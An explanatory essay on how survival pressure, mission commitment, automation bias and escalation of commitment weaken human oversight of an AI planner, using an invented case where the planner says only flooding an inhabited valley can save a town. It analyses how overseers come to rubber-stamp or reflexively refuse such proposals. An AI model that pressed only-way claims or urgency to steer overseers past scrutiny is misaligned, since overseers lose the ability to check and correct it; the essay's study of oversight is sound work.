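# How survival pressure and mission commitment weaken human oversight of AI proposals

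## Overseeing a drastic proposal from an AI

Human oversight of an AI system means people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. One common form is approval, in which the system proposes an action and an overseer (a person or body with the authority to decide) approves, changes or refuses it. Approval is hardest to get right in an emergency. A flood or an attack may leave only hours to decide, and the system may propose something the overseer would normally reject, justifying it as the only way to save the people in the overseer's care. The overseer can make a mistake by approving such a proposal or by refusing it. Evidence on why people decide as they do under this pressure comes mainly from psychology, the study of organisations and research on automation.

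Armed forces already rely on AI in life-and-death decisions. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the United States used the AI-enabled Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

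How much people should leave to such systems became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though Amodei had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favour of human control without naming Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that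 he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story. A drastic proposal in an emergency involves both, since an AI that proposes the task of opening a floodgate is also proposing whose valley to flood, which is a decision about governing.

### The flood case

In an invented example, the flood case, a river town of 40,000 people has an emergency board that uses an AI planner. Two years ago, the board followed the planner's advice to raise the levee rather than move people away from the river. Last week, the board postponed an evacuation, again on the planner's advice. According to the planner's latest output, the only way to save the town is to flood an inhabited valley within three hours. The flooding requires the board's approval.

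An action is drastic if it does grave harm or cannot be undone, and if the overseers would refuse it in normal times. Flooding the valley is an example. Closing a bridge for the night would do no grave harm and could be reversed, so a board could decide on it easily.

The board is also under survival pressure, the belief that its own people will die or be destroyed unless something is done soon. This belief counts as survival pressure whether or not it is correct, and it can weigh on the overseers just as heavily when the forecast behind it is wrong.

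Mission commitment is attachment to a goal, and to the people it serves, that is strong enough to shape what a person believes and will accept. It isn't a defect in itself, since a board indifferent to the town would protect it poorly. The board's members presumably took the job because they care what happens to the town, but they may care less about the valley or know fewer people there.

The planner's statement that only flooding the valley can save the people is an only-way claim. It covers every other option, including ones nobody has mentioned, so the board cannot check it just by examining the plan.

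### What a decision-support system does

The planner is a decision-support system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses that term for algorithms that solve complex problems and can suggest answers for a human expert to accept or reject.

Maven shows the sequence in practice. CSIS reports that the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for possible targets and mark them with yellow boxes on the user's screen. Human analysts remain responsible for checking these labels. Another algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could carry out a given strike. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the attack from the same screen. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that such software could help with nearly any decision process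 that has to make sense of large volumes of mixed data, and works through ammunition resupply as one example. The same sequence could be used outside war. Flood-planning software, for example, would take in river-gauge and rainfall data, forecast the water level, and simulate and rank possible responses.

The ranking that reaches the overseer already depends on which roads the planner counts as passable, which responses it simulates and what it treats as saving the town. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, makes the general point that a system's output reflects a chain of intermediate steps and can frame the choices a person sees. If the person then accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whoever signs it. An overseer given five ranked options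 can at least compare them, but a proposal presented as the only way leaves nothing to compare it with.

### What a human approval adds

Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Iran war, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement that CSET quotes. Humans can hold the final decision in more than one way. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate from a switch. With a gate, as in the flood board's case, nothing happens until the human approves. With a switch, the system acts by default and the human can stop or change the action. When time is short, an overseer who cannot decide has in effect refused the action if there is a gate, but approved it if there is a switch.

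An approval gate delays action, which is worthwhile only if the overseer contributes something, such as information the planner lacks. A board member may know of a farm track, missing from the planner's map, that buses could use to leave town, or may be able to learn more by phoning someone in the valley.

Oversight also requires judgement. A forecast can estimate how high the water will rise, but even a better forecast can't settle how much harm to the valley is acceptable to save the town. The overseer can also use judgement to check the forecast, provided their view doesn't come from it. Baum and Laux note that two people in the same position can differ on this point, with one forming a view independently and the other forming it through the system. A board that knows the river only from the planner's display is badly placed to notice that the display is wrong.

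Then there is authority. The valley's residents never agreed to let a piece of software decide what happens to their homes. A public body at least holds its powers under law, and other people can challenge its orders or remove its members. (Whether a town's board should have power over a neighbouring valley is a fair question, and one that the planner cannot settle either.)

Approval should also make somebody responsible, which takes more than a signature. *Don't blame me*, a 2026 paper on the moral responsibility of overseers, gives two usual conditions for responsibility. The person's actions must have led to the outcome, and the person must have understood the situation well enough. A board with three hours and one screen could easily meet the first condition and fail the second, which would make its members closer to scapegoats than to decision-makers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube,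 Langer and colleagues (2026) regard this as the most serious danger of badly designed oversight: people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it, and everyone else believes that a human is in control.

EDPS adopts four conditions for real control from earlier research. The overseer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the agency to override the system when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing risk that takes account of everyone the decision affects. Organizations can easily grant agency on paper but withhold it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

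In the flood case, the first condition holds because the board can refuse. The other three are harder to meet. Three hours is little time to gather information. A member who dreads being responsible for the town drowning may not feel free to say no, even if the rules allow it. Strong mission commitment could do the most damage to the fourth condition, which requires concern for the valley as well as the town.

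The EU's AI Act, in *Article 14* as the European Commission publishes it, will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to deliver them in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for one class of high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. It covers what overseers are able to do, but a frightened board may still not use those abilities.

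### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer can make two mistakes: approving an action that the facts available at the time did not justify (wrongful approval), and refusing one that they did justify (wrongful refusal).

| | The facts justify flooding the valley | The facts do not justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The board approves | Sound approval | Wrongful approval |
| The board refuses | Wrongful refusal | Sound refusal |

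If the planner is right, refusing its proposal will leave the people of the town to drown. Refusal can still seem safe because it leaves the valley alone. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which harmful inaction drew less blame than harmful action even when the results were the same, but less blame for refusing would not protect the people of the town.

Suppose an AI planner makes ten drastic proposals over the years, and the facts justify four of them. A board that approves everything wrongly approves six proposals, while a board that refuses everything wrongly refuses four. Both are equally useless as overseers because neither examines the individual cases, and the town could replace either one with a standing instruction and lose nothing.

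Wrongly approving drastic proposals may do more or less damage than wrongly refusing them, depending on how often such proposals have merit and how bad each mistake is. Where justified proposals are very rare, a flat ban might well do less harm than judging case by case. But someone has to argue for the ban and count wrongful refusals among its harms, which an overseer who refuses by reflex has not done.

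Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the machine. The bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when nobody inspects a stretch of levee that the planner has not flagged. In an error of commission, they act on wrong advice. A machine that is usually right deserves a good deal of reliance, so following its advice is not in itself automation bias.

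Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments. In the first, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Different groups first saw a statistical model's results on 15 students, their own results, both or neither. All participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. They had seen it make mistakes, and people lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes. Only a few dollars were at stake, so the experiments establish the tendency but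 don't show how strong it would be in a flood, when lives are at risk.

The flood board has reason to worry about both automation bias and aversion to the planner. It has followed the planner twice, and doing so may have become a habit. But if postponing the evacuation now looks like a blunder, the members may be so angry with the planner that they reject a proposal that happens to be right. They should treat the blunder as evidence about the planner's accuracy, but give it no more weight than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues warn that aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, yet rule-makers have mostly worried about automation bias. Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of over-reliance but contains no matching warning about unwarranted distrust.

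### When oversight has eroded

Oversight weakens when overseers approve a proposal for reasons unrelated to its merits. For example, a town board reviewing an AI planner's proposal to flood a valley might approve it because refusing would look like admitting the board was wrong to trust the planner last week, or because the chair wants it and nobody cares to argue.

The risk that 40,000 people may die is about as strong a reason for drastic action as there could be, and a board can give that risk great weight and still do its job. It fails when it lets fear replace evidence it still had time to get. One test is to imagine a weaker case for the proposal, such as one where the map plainly shows a road out of town that is still open. If the board would have approved the proposal anyway, it did not decide on the merits.

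A bad outcome alone therefore does not prove that oversight has eroded. Suppose the board questions the forecast, checks the roads, finds no alternative and floods the valley, and engineers discover a month later that the levee would have held. If nobody could have known this during those three hours, the approval may still have been justified. Conversely, a board that signs without reading may happen to approve the right proposal. That approval is not wrongful, but the board's oversight has still eroded. An investigator could not tell this from casualty figures, and would need to know what the members asked before they signed and what they would have taken as a reason to refuse.

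## The argument that only one action can save the people

The flood board can't judge the planner's proposal in one go, because the case for flooding the valley joins several claims that need different evidence. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The threat is real and fatal. If nobody acts, the levee will fail and people in the town will die.
2. No other option would save them.
3. Flooding the valley would save them.
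4. The board has to act now.
5. The harm to the people in the valley is permissible.

The first four premises are factual and the fifth is moral. If any of the five is false, the argument fails, though flooding could still be the best choice for a different reason. If an evacuation had a fair chance of success, the claim that only flooding can save the people would be false, but the board might still prefer flooding if it were much more likely to work.

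### Checking the factual premises

The threat is less likely to be real if an inspection found the levee sound or an upstream gauge shows the river already falling. The threat could also be real without being fatal, if the water would rise slowly enough for people to climb the stairs. The best reason for doubt is that a predicted disaster usually depends on several events. The rain has to continue, the river has to reach a certain height, the levee has to give way, and people have to be in the water's path. If each event has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is only about 66%.

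Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) makes a similar objection to an argument by Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. Rubio said that Iran posed an imminent threat to the United States because Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would then strike US forces. That threat depended on two events, either of which might not have happened. A disaster is less likely when it depends on several uncertain events, but that doesn't remove the case for acting. A board can't be certain that a levee will break until it does, so it needs to estimate the chance of a break and weigh that against the harm of flooding.

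Finding one other option that would save the town is enough to disprove the claim that nothing else would. That option might be a bus route along the farm track, a sluice that drains into empty fields, or a smaller release of water into the valley. Proving the claim is much harder because nobody can list every option, so a sceptic could conclude that the board should never accept it. Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war* comes close to this position on warfare, arguing that there are always morally better alternatives to attacking civilians. But that argument is as sweeping as the claim that only one action would work, and a morally better option may still leave the town under water. Instead of proof, the board can reasonably ask for a search for alternatives that was as thorough as time allowed.

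*Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) defines necessity as a defence open to a state whose only way to safeguard an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril is to breach an obligation to a less imperilled state. A lawful alternative defeats the plea, even if it costs more or is less convenient. Britain had a good case in 1967, when the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall. The government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, but only after other remedies had failed, and no country protested. Hungary had a weaker case when it abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube and pleaded necessity. The International Court of Justice was not convinced that Hungary had no other way of dealing with the problems.

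The danger to the town is not evidence that flooding the valley would save it, though people can easily overlook this. The valley might fill before the river dropped far enough, or the gate might jam. Probably nobody has flooded this valley before, so the estimate may come entirely from the planner's own simulation. Engineers can check the simulation against records of past high water. Even if they still have doubts, the board need not refuse, since an action with a modest chance of success may be worth taking when everything else is hopeless.

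The board does not have to act now if it can wait an hour and lose little, or if a smaller step would keep the choice open, such as sending a crew to the gate and warning the valley's residents. The same planner supplied both the deadline and the proposal, so an error in its forecast could affect both. Some deadlines are real, though. Water takes time to spread across a valley, so the last useful moment to open the gate comes well before the river tops the levee.

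### The decision rule

The board can combine the factual premises into one rule, which is to approve the flooding if

p(q − r)L > H

Here p is the chance that the threat is real. If it is real, q is the chance that flooding the valley would save the town, and r is the chance that the best alternative would. L is the number of lives at risk in the town, and H is the expected number of deaths in the valley if it is flooded.

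The rule comes from comparing expected deaths. If the board chooses the alternative, expected deaths are p(1 − r)L. If it floods the valley, they are p(1 − q)L in the town plus H in the valley. Flooding gives the lower total when p(q − r)L is greater than H. H is not multiplied by p because the valley's residents face the water even if the levee would have held.

Suppose that 2,000 of the town's 40,000 people would die if the levee failed, and that flooding would kill 60 people in the valley.

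| Situation | p | q | r | Expected lives saved by flooding | Expected deaths in the valley | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 1,440 | 60 | Approve |
| Good evacuation plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 90 | 60 | Approve |
| Good evacuation plan, doubtful forecast | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 50 | 60 | Refuse |

The only-way claim is that r = 0. Accepting it makes flooding look sixteen times as valuable as it would be with a good evacuation plan. It also makes the quality of the forecast almost irrelevant, because with no alternative, the board should flood the valley even if the threat has only a 4% chance of being real. With the evacuation plan, that chance has to be above 60%. A board that accepts the only-way claim without examining it therefore has very little left to decide.

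Disproving the claim that only flooding can save the town isn't enough to justify a refusal. If the threat has a 90% chance of being real, an alternative needs about a 77% chance of working before the board should prefer it. Suppose a member finds an evacuation route with a 50% chance of working, and the board refuses to flood because the planner was wrong that there was no other option. That refusal would be wrongful, because flooding would have saved 540 more lives in the town, on average, while killing 60 people in the valley.

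The board can also change the proposal, for example by adding a warning. If the warning would get enough people out of the valley to cut expected deaths from 60 to 30, flooding would become worthwhile even with the doubtful forecast and the good evacuation plan, because it would save 50 people.

The rule assumes that the alternative kills nobody. If an evacuation would cause A deaths, for example among hospital patients, the board should compare the gain from flooding with H − A. The rule also assumes that the board must pick one option, but the board might start an evacuation and flood the valley only if the evacuation stalls. Injuries and ruined homes are not counted. A real board would also have rough ranges instead of exact probabilities, which matters most when the alternative is nearly as good as flooding. In the second row of the table, raising r from 0.75 to 0.78 would turn approval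 into refusal.

### What the planner's word is worth

The planner's report that no alternative exists is evidence, but its strength depends on how often the planner would make the same report when an alternative does exist. Suppose the board thinks, before it reads the proposal, that there is a 20% chance that no alternative exists. Suppose also that when no alternative exists, the planner reports "only way" 95% of the time.

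In 100 such emergencies, 20 have no alternative, and the planner reports "only way" in 19 of them. If it also reports "only way" in 60% of the 80 that do have an alternative, it makes 48 false reports, so only 19 of its 67 reports are true. After such a report, the board should raise its estimate of the chance that no alternative exists from 20% to 28%. If the planner makes the false report in just 5% of those 80 emergencies, it makes four false reports, so 19 of its 23 reports are true and the board's estimate should rise to 83%.

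The 95% figure is the same in both calculations, so a supplier who advertises it tells the board very little. The board needs the rate of false reports, which engineers can estimate by running the planner on emergencies where they know another option exists. This rate can be high even if the software isn't broken. If the planner simulates five responses and finds that only one works, it may report that response as the only way, even though a sixth that it didn't simulate might also work.

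A second planner would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Even then, matching reports from two planners that each make the false report 60% of the time would raise the chance from 20% to only 39%. If both use a map that lacks the farm track, the second report adds almost no evidence.

A 28% chance that no alternative exists leaves a 72% chance that one does, which is a strong reason to look for it but a weaker reason to refuse the proposal. In the decision rule, r stands for the best option that the board can actually carry out, so an evacuation route counts only if someone finds it. The search may also go badly, because stress and deadlines make people consider fewer options.

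### The price of a delay

Looking for alternatives or checking the forecast takes time, and the board can estimate the harm from that delay too. Suppose the threat has a 50% chance of being real, flooding has an 80% chance of working and the best alternative has a 50% chance. Flooding the valley at once would save an expected 300 more lives in the town than the alternative but kill 60 people in the valley, for an expected net gain of 240 lives.

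Now suppose engineers could find out whether the threat is real by inspecting the levee for an hour. Half the time they would find that the levee will hold, and the board would leave the valley alone. Otherwise the board would flood the valley an hour late, with a lower chance of success. If the delay cuts that chance by 2 percentage points, to 78%, flooding saves a net 500 lives when the threat is real. The threat is real half the time, so waiting saves a net 250 lives on average, which is better than acting at once. If the delay cuts the chance by 5 points, the average drops to 220 and the board should not wait.

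The inspection reduces total expected deaths if it lowers the chance of success by less than 3 percentage points. It avoids 30 expected deaths in the valley because it prevents a needless flood half the time. Each percentage point of lost success adds 10 expected deaths in the town, because 1% of 2,000 is 20 and the threat is real half the time.

In general, the most that the board should give up for such an inspection is (1 − p)H/pL. If the threat has a 90% chance of being real, the limit is a third of a percentage point, so almost any delay is too long. If the chance is 20%, the board can give up as much as 12 points. A doubtful threat therefore justifies a longer inspection, but only if the inspection could change the board's decision.

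These calculations assume that the inspection gives a definite answer, that the alternative has no downsides, and that delay does not make the alternative less likely to work. The last assumption is more realistic if the town starts evacuating while the engineers are at the levee. If the buses wait for the engineers, the hour's delay may leave too little time to evacuate.

### How imminent the danger must be

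International lawyers have long argued about how close an attack must be before a state may use force to prevent it, which they call anticipatory self-defence. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States, seized the Caroline, a steamer that had been carrying supplies to the rebels, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", with no time to deliberate, and that the force had stayed within what that necessity required. Lawyers now call these requirements the Caroline test.

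"No choice of means" is a claim that only one action will work, and "instant" is a claim that the action can't wait. Taken literally, the test would rule out any decision that a board had time to discuss, including one made in three hours. The test is more useful to the flood board as a reminder that both claims need proof.

*The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes stricter and looser standards for when a state may act in self-defence. The strictest permits it only once an attack is in progress. The loosest, the "last window of opportunity" test, permits a state to act when waiting would mean losing the chance to defend itself, however far off the attack may be. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt supports the last-window test because he thinks it would be absurd to make a state take the first hit, but he requires that the attack be almost certain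 and that the attacker have irrevocably committed to it.

Opinio Juris objects that the test makes honest mistakes about another state's intentions too likely and gives aggressors an easy pretext. Schmitt's own writing shows how the conditions can loosen. In 2022, discussing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he required that the other side be capable of an attack. In 2025, discussing Israel's strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, he thought it reasonable to include a capability the other side was likely to acquire soon. Schmitt might answer that nuclear weapons are a special case because of the damage they do, but anyone facing a grave enough danger, including the flood board, could make the same kind of exception.

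The law remains disputed. Opinio Juris counts at most four states in favour of the last-window test and 120 against it. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, says the International Court of Justice has not formally decided whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. Lawyers disagreed again over the 2026 war with Iran. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the strikes partly as anticipatory self-defence, while the Law Gazette says the US reasons appear to fall short even of the Caroline test.

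The last-window test suits a flood better than a war. A river has no intentions for the board to misread, and nobody can negotiate with it or deter it. The window is also physical, since the water needs time to leave the river. But an official who wants the valley flooded for other reasons can still announce that time is running out as a pretext, just as a government can.

Just Security also objects to Rubio's argument on the ground that a state cannot plead necessity against a danger that it is helping to create or could have prevented. The United States had planned the attack on Iran jointly with Israel for months. International law also denies the necessity defence to a state that contributed substantially to its own emergency, and this counted against Hungary in the Danube case. The flood board similarly contributed to its emergency by postponing the evacuation last week. Barring the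 board from pleading necessity would be harsh, however, because it would mean letting the town drown when most of the victims had no part in the postponement. The board's mistake is instead a good reason to compensate the valley and to look hard at why the planner now finds no alternative.

### Whether necessity makes the harm permissible

An action can be the only way to save people and still be wrong. English judges decided such a case in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884). A storm had left three seamen and a 17-year-old boy, Richard Parker, in an open boat in the South Atlantic with two tins of turnips and no water. On the twentieth day Thomas Dudley, with Edwin Stephens's agreement, killed Parker, who was lying helpless after drinking seawater. The third man, Brooks, had refused to agree, and nobody had asked the boy. The three men fed on Parker's body until a ship rescued them four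 days after the killing.

The jury found that there was "no appreciable chance of saving life" except by killing someone. They also found that the men would probably have died without the food, and that Parker would likely have died first. The judges still held that the killing was murder and imposed a death sentence, which the Crown later commuted to six months' imprisonment.

The judges argued that the killing would have been unnecessary if a ship had come the next day, and useless if no ship had ever come. This leaves out what actually happened, which is that a ship came late enough for the food to matter and soon enough for the men to survive on it.

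Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, had a better argument, which was that the defence would let the person who gains from a killing judge whether it was necessary. He also asked how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives, and why it was more necessary to kill the boy than one of the men. The judgment, the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, deals with private homicide and excludes the incidents of war. It also quotes a commission on the criminal law that would not say necessity was always a defence, or that it never was.

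Unlike the men in the boat, the flood board is a public body acting for other people, although its members may live in the town. Dudley's plan also required Parker's death, whereas flooding the valley would protect the town just as well if everyone in the valley got out first. Many philosophers think it is worse to kill people as a means to an end than to cause deaths as a side effect, which makes the flooding easier to defend than the killing of Parker. Coleridge's question about who decides still applies, since the town's board would be judging whether people in the valley should die for the town. If a second valley could take the water, the board would also need a reason for choosing this one.

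The philosopher Michael Walzer goes further than the judges and allows some deliberate killing of innocent people in war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he argues that a community in a "supreme emergency" may attack civilians if it has no other way to avert an imminent danger "of an unusual and horrifying kind". His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, which he defends with some hesitation. The permission therefore ends once defeat is no longer imminent, even if the war continues.

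Igor Primoratz, writing for the LSE in 2013, calls Walzer's standard "vague and too permissive" because it covers threats to a political community's survival and freedom. He would consider attacks on civilians only if an entire people faced imminent extermination or ethnic cleansing. Bellamy would protect civilians even then. Lund (2011) argues in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* that Walzer's exemption is tightly limited and rests on the value of political community, which depends on more than the number of its members. Philosophers disagree just as widely about terrorism in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some would justify it by its good consequences, while others reject it absolutely or almost absolutely.

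The flood would not meet Primoratz's test and probably would not meet Walzer's. Two thousand deaths would be a catastrophe, but 95% of the town's people would live and the town could recover. Both tests concern deliberate attacks on civilians, and the valley's deaths would be a side effect, so failing the tests does not rule out flooding the valley. But it means that a board member who says the town's survival is at stake has not shown that the usual limits no longer apply. The board still has to weigh the deaths on each side.

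### Whether to count every life equally

The decision rule gives a life in the valley the same weight as a life in the town, but a board with strong mission commitment may be tempted to give valley lives less weight. If the board multiplies H by a weight, w, it approves flooding when p(q − r)L is greater than wH. With the good evacuation plan and the doubtful forecast, flooding saves 50 lives in the town and causes 60 deaths in the valley, so the board should refuse. If it counts each valley death as half a death, the 60 deaths count as 30 and the board approves, even though the danger from the river is the same.

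One can also argue that valley deaths should count for more than town deaths, because the board would cause them, whereas the river would cause the deaths in the town. The valley's residents also haven't agreed to the risk, and may have had no vote in choosing the board. If each valley death counts double, the board should refuse to flood when the forecast is strong and the evacuation plan is good, because the valley deaths would count as 120, more than the 90 deaths that flooding is expected to prevent in the town. If there is no alternative to flooding, each valley death would have to count more than 24 times as much as a town death to justify refusing. The choice of weight therefore matters most when the town has a decent alternative, which is another reason to find out whether it has one.

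Some people would refuse whatever the numbers, because they believe it is always wrong to kill innocent people. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that absolute rules like this face problems when it is only probable that they apply. Opening any floodgate carries some chance of drowning somebody, so a rule that forbids even the slightest chance would forbid opening one at all. A rule that forbids only certain killing would hardly ever apply. Setting a cut-off doesn't help much. A rule against any action with more than a 5% chance of killing someone would allow two separate actions with a 4% chance each, but would forbid a single plan that combined them, since the plan's chance is about 8%. These difficulties make it hard to run an emergency board on an absolute rule, though they don't show that killing is just one harm to be weighed among others.

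Rejecting the absolute rule does not justify the flooding either. Statman's *Moral Tragedies, Supreme Emergencies and National-Defence* (2006) considers a group that can defend itself against another group only by using force that fails the standard conditions for self-defence. Most people would not want the group to surrender to an evil power, but Statman thinks this view is hard to justify. The flood board's position is even harder to justify, because the people in the valley are not threatening anyone.

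Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* asks whether the supreme-emergency exemption applies neutrally, so that our enemies could use it too. The flood board can similarly ask whether the town would accept its decision rule if the valley had its own board, whose AI planner proposed breaching the town's levee to save the valley. If the rule gives deaths on both sides equal weight, both boards would get the same answer from the same numbers, so in that sense it is neutral. A rule that discounts the other side's deaths is not neutral, because the town's board would object if the valley's board used it.

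Even a neutral rule puts small places at a disadvantage, because it will usually direct the water to where fewer people live. The valley's residents could accept that every life counts equally and still call the rule unfair, since they carry the risk each time and the town gets the benefit. They could ask for a say in choosing who decides, and for compensation afterwards. International law allows for compensation even when a plea of necessity succeeds, and Hungary accepted that it would owe some. The residents could also ask for enough warning to leave, which would reduce the number of deaths the board has to weigh.

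## Escalation of commitment

Two years ago the flood board raised the levee instead of moving people away from the river, and last week it postponed an evacuation. These decisions may affect how the members judge the planner's proposal, even though neither changes how high the river will rise in the next three hours. Psychologists call one such influence escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it.

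The investment can be money, time, effort or reputation. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) cites research that found escalation in the building of the Sydney Opera House, Denver's airport and the Shoreham nuclear power plant. The paper's own experiments suggest that language models can also escalate commitment under some conditions.

### Persistence, sunk costs and loyalty

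Continuing a project after bad news is often right. Suppose a town has spent $10 million on a half-built levee and needs another $4 million to finish it. The $10 million is gone whatever the town does, so it should weigh only the remaining $4 million against the flood damage the levee would prevent. If the levee would prevent $6 million of damage, the town should finish it, even though the total cost of $14 million is more than the levee is worth. If it would prevent only $3 million, the town should stop. Escalation of commitment would mean finishing the levee anyway because the town can't bear to have wasted the $10 million.

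Past spending can still matter indirectly. Finishing the levee costs only $4 million because it is already partly built. So to judge whether a board that continues after a setback is escalating, an observer needs to know what else the board could have done and why it continued. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) treats the opposite mistake, abandoning a successful course too early, as another common and costly error.

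The sunk-cost effect occurs when money, time or effort that can't be recovered influences a decision. It can occur without escalation, when nothing is failing and there is nothing more to pay. For example, theatre-goers who paid more for a season ticket went to more plays over the next six months. Sunk costs can cause escalation, but so can other things, such as a wish to protect one's reputation.

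Loyalty is commitment to people or to a promise. If the board has promised the valley's residents an hour's warning before any release of water, the promise gives them a claim on the board and is a good reason to wait, even when waiting has drawbacks. Money spent on a levee gives nobody such a claim, but onlookers may not separate the two. *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, reports experiments with 3,888 participants in total. Observers saw people who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. The observers may have been right, since the paper concludes that such people are trustworthy as well as trusted. A board member can therefore gain public trust even by sticking with a bad decision.

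### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, published the classic experiment in 1976 under the title *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*. His participants, 240 business students, played a financial executive at a company whose profits were falling. The experiment had three steps:

1. Some students read financial figures for the company's two divisions, consumer products and industrial products, and chose which one would receive $10 million for research and development. They justified the choice briefly and wrote their names on the case materials. Other students read that a previous executive had made the choice.
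2. The students then learned what had happened over the next five years. Some read that the funded division had become profitable while the other kept losing money, and the rest read the reverse.
3. Each student divided another $20 million between the divisions in any way they liked. Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

To the nearest half million dollars, the average amounts were:

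| | The funded division did badly | The funded division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The student made the first choice | $13 million | $9 million |
| Someone else made the first choice | $9.5 million | $8.5 million |

An even split would have given each division $10 million. Giving $9.5 million to a failing division isn't necessarily a mistake, because a struggling division might need research more. The evidence for escalation is that students who had chosen the failing division gave it about $3.5 million more than students who had inherited it, although both groups saw the same poor results.

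The gap may be partly rational, because some of it could come from an honest difference of opinion about the divisions rather than a desire to defend a past decision. Students who chose a division presumably thought it had the better prospects, and some may still have thought so after five bad years. Students who inherited the choice might have preferred the other division all along.

### Why people put in more

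Self-justification could explain why having made the first choice matters in Staw's result. People who give up on a project they chose have to admit that starting it was a mistake, while those who put in more can still hope they were right.

Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments, including a direct replication of a widely cited study, and found no tendency for people responsible for a failure to seek out information that flatters their decision, even though a wish to justify themselves might lead them to do so. They may still weigh what they find in a biased way, so a record showing that the flood board consulted every river gauge would not rule out escalation.

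A second explanation is that people hate waste, so they carry on to avoid having spent the money for nothing. This could affect even someone who inherited the project. Past spending can also distort the forecast, because people who have sunk money into a project rate its chance of success higher than people who haven't. A board might therefore believe it is considering only future prospects when past spending has already influenced its estimate of them.

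Nearness to completion may also matter, if people value finishing something for its own sake. During a flood, a crew that has piled sandbags all night may want to finish the wall even after engineers have told them that the water will come round the end of it. This effect is hard to separate from sunk cost, since a project that is 90% complete has usually spent most of its budget, and from sound judgment, since the last 10% may cost little.

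The remaining explanation is loss framing. Stopping makes a loss certain, while continuing offers some chance of escaping it at the risk of losing more. Someone who sees the choice this way may prefer the gamble, a tendency described by prospect theory. The same person might stop if asked only where the next $20 million would do the most good.

By 2012, researchers had proposed so many causes of escalation that *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the studies in a meta-analysis to compare them. Later researchers have drawn on that review to argue that anticipated regret has a strong influence. A manager is likely to continue a project if they expect to regret dropping it should it later succeed, but likely to stop if they expect to regret wasting more money.

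### How well the findings hold up

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result, which is a reason for caution in applying it to an emergency board. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave 365 participants a Polish translation of his scenario. They gave more to the funded division when it had done well, whereas Staw's students had given more when it had done badly. Having made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference to how much participants gave, even when the division was failing.

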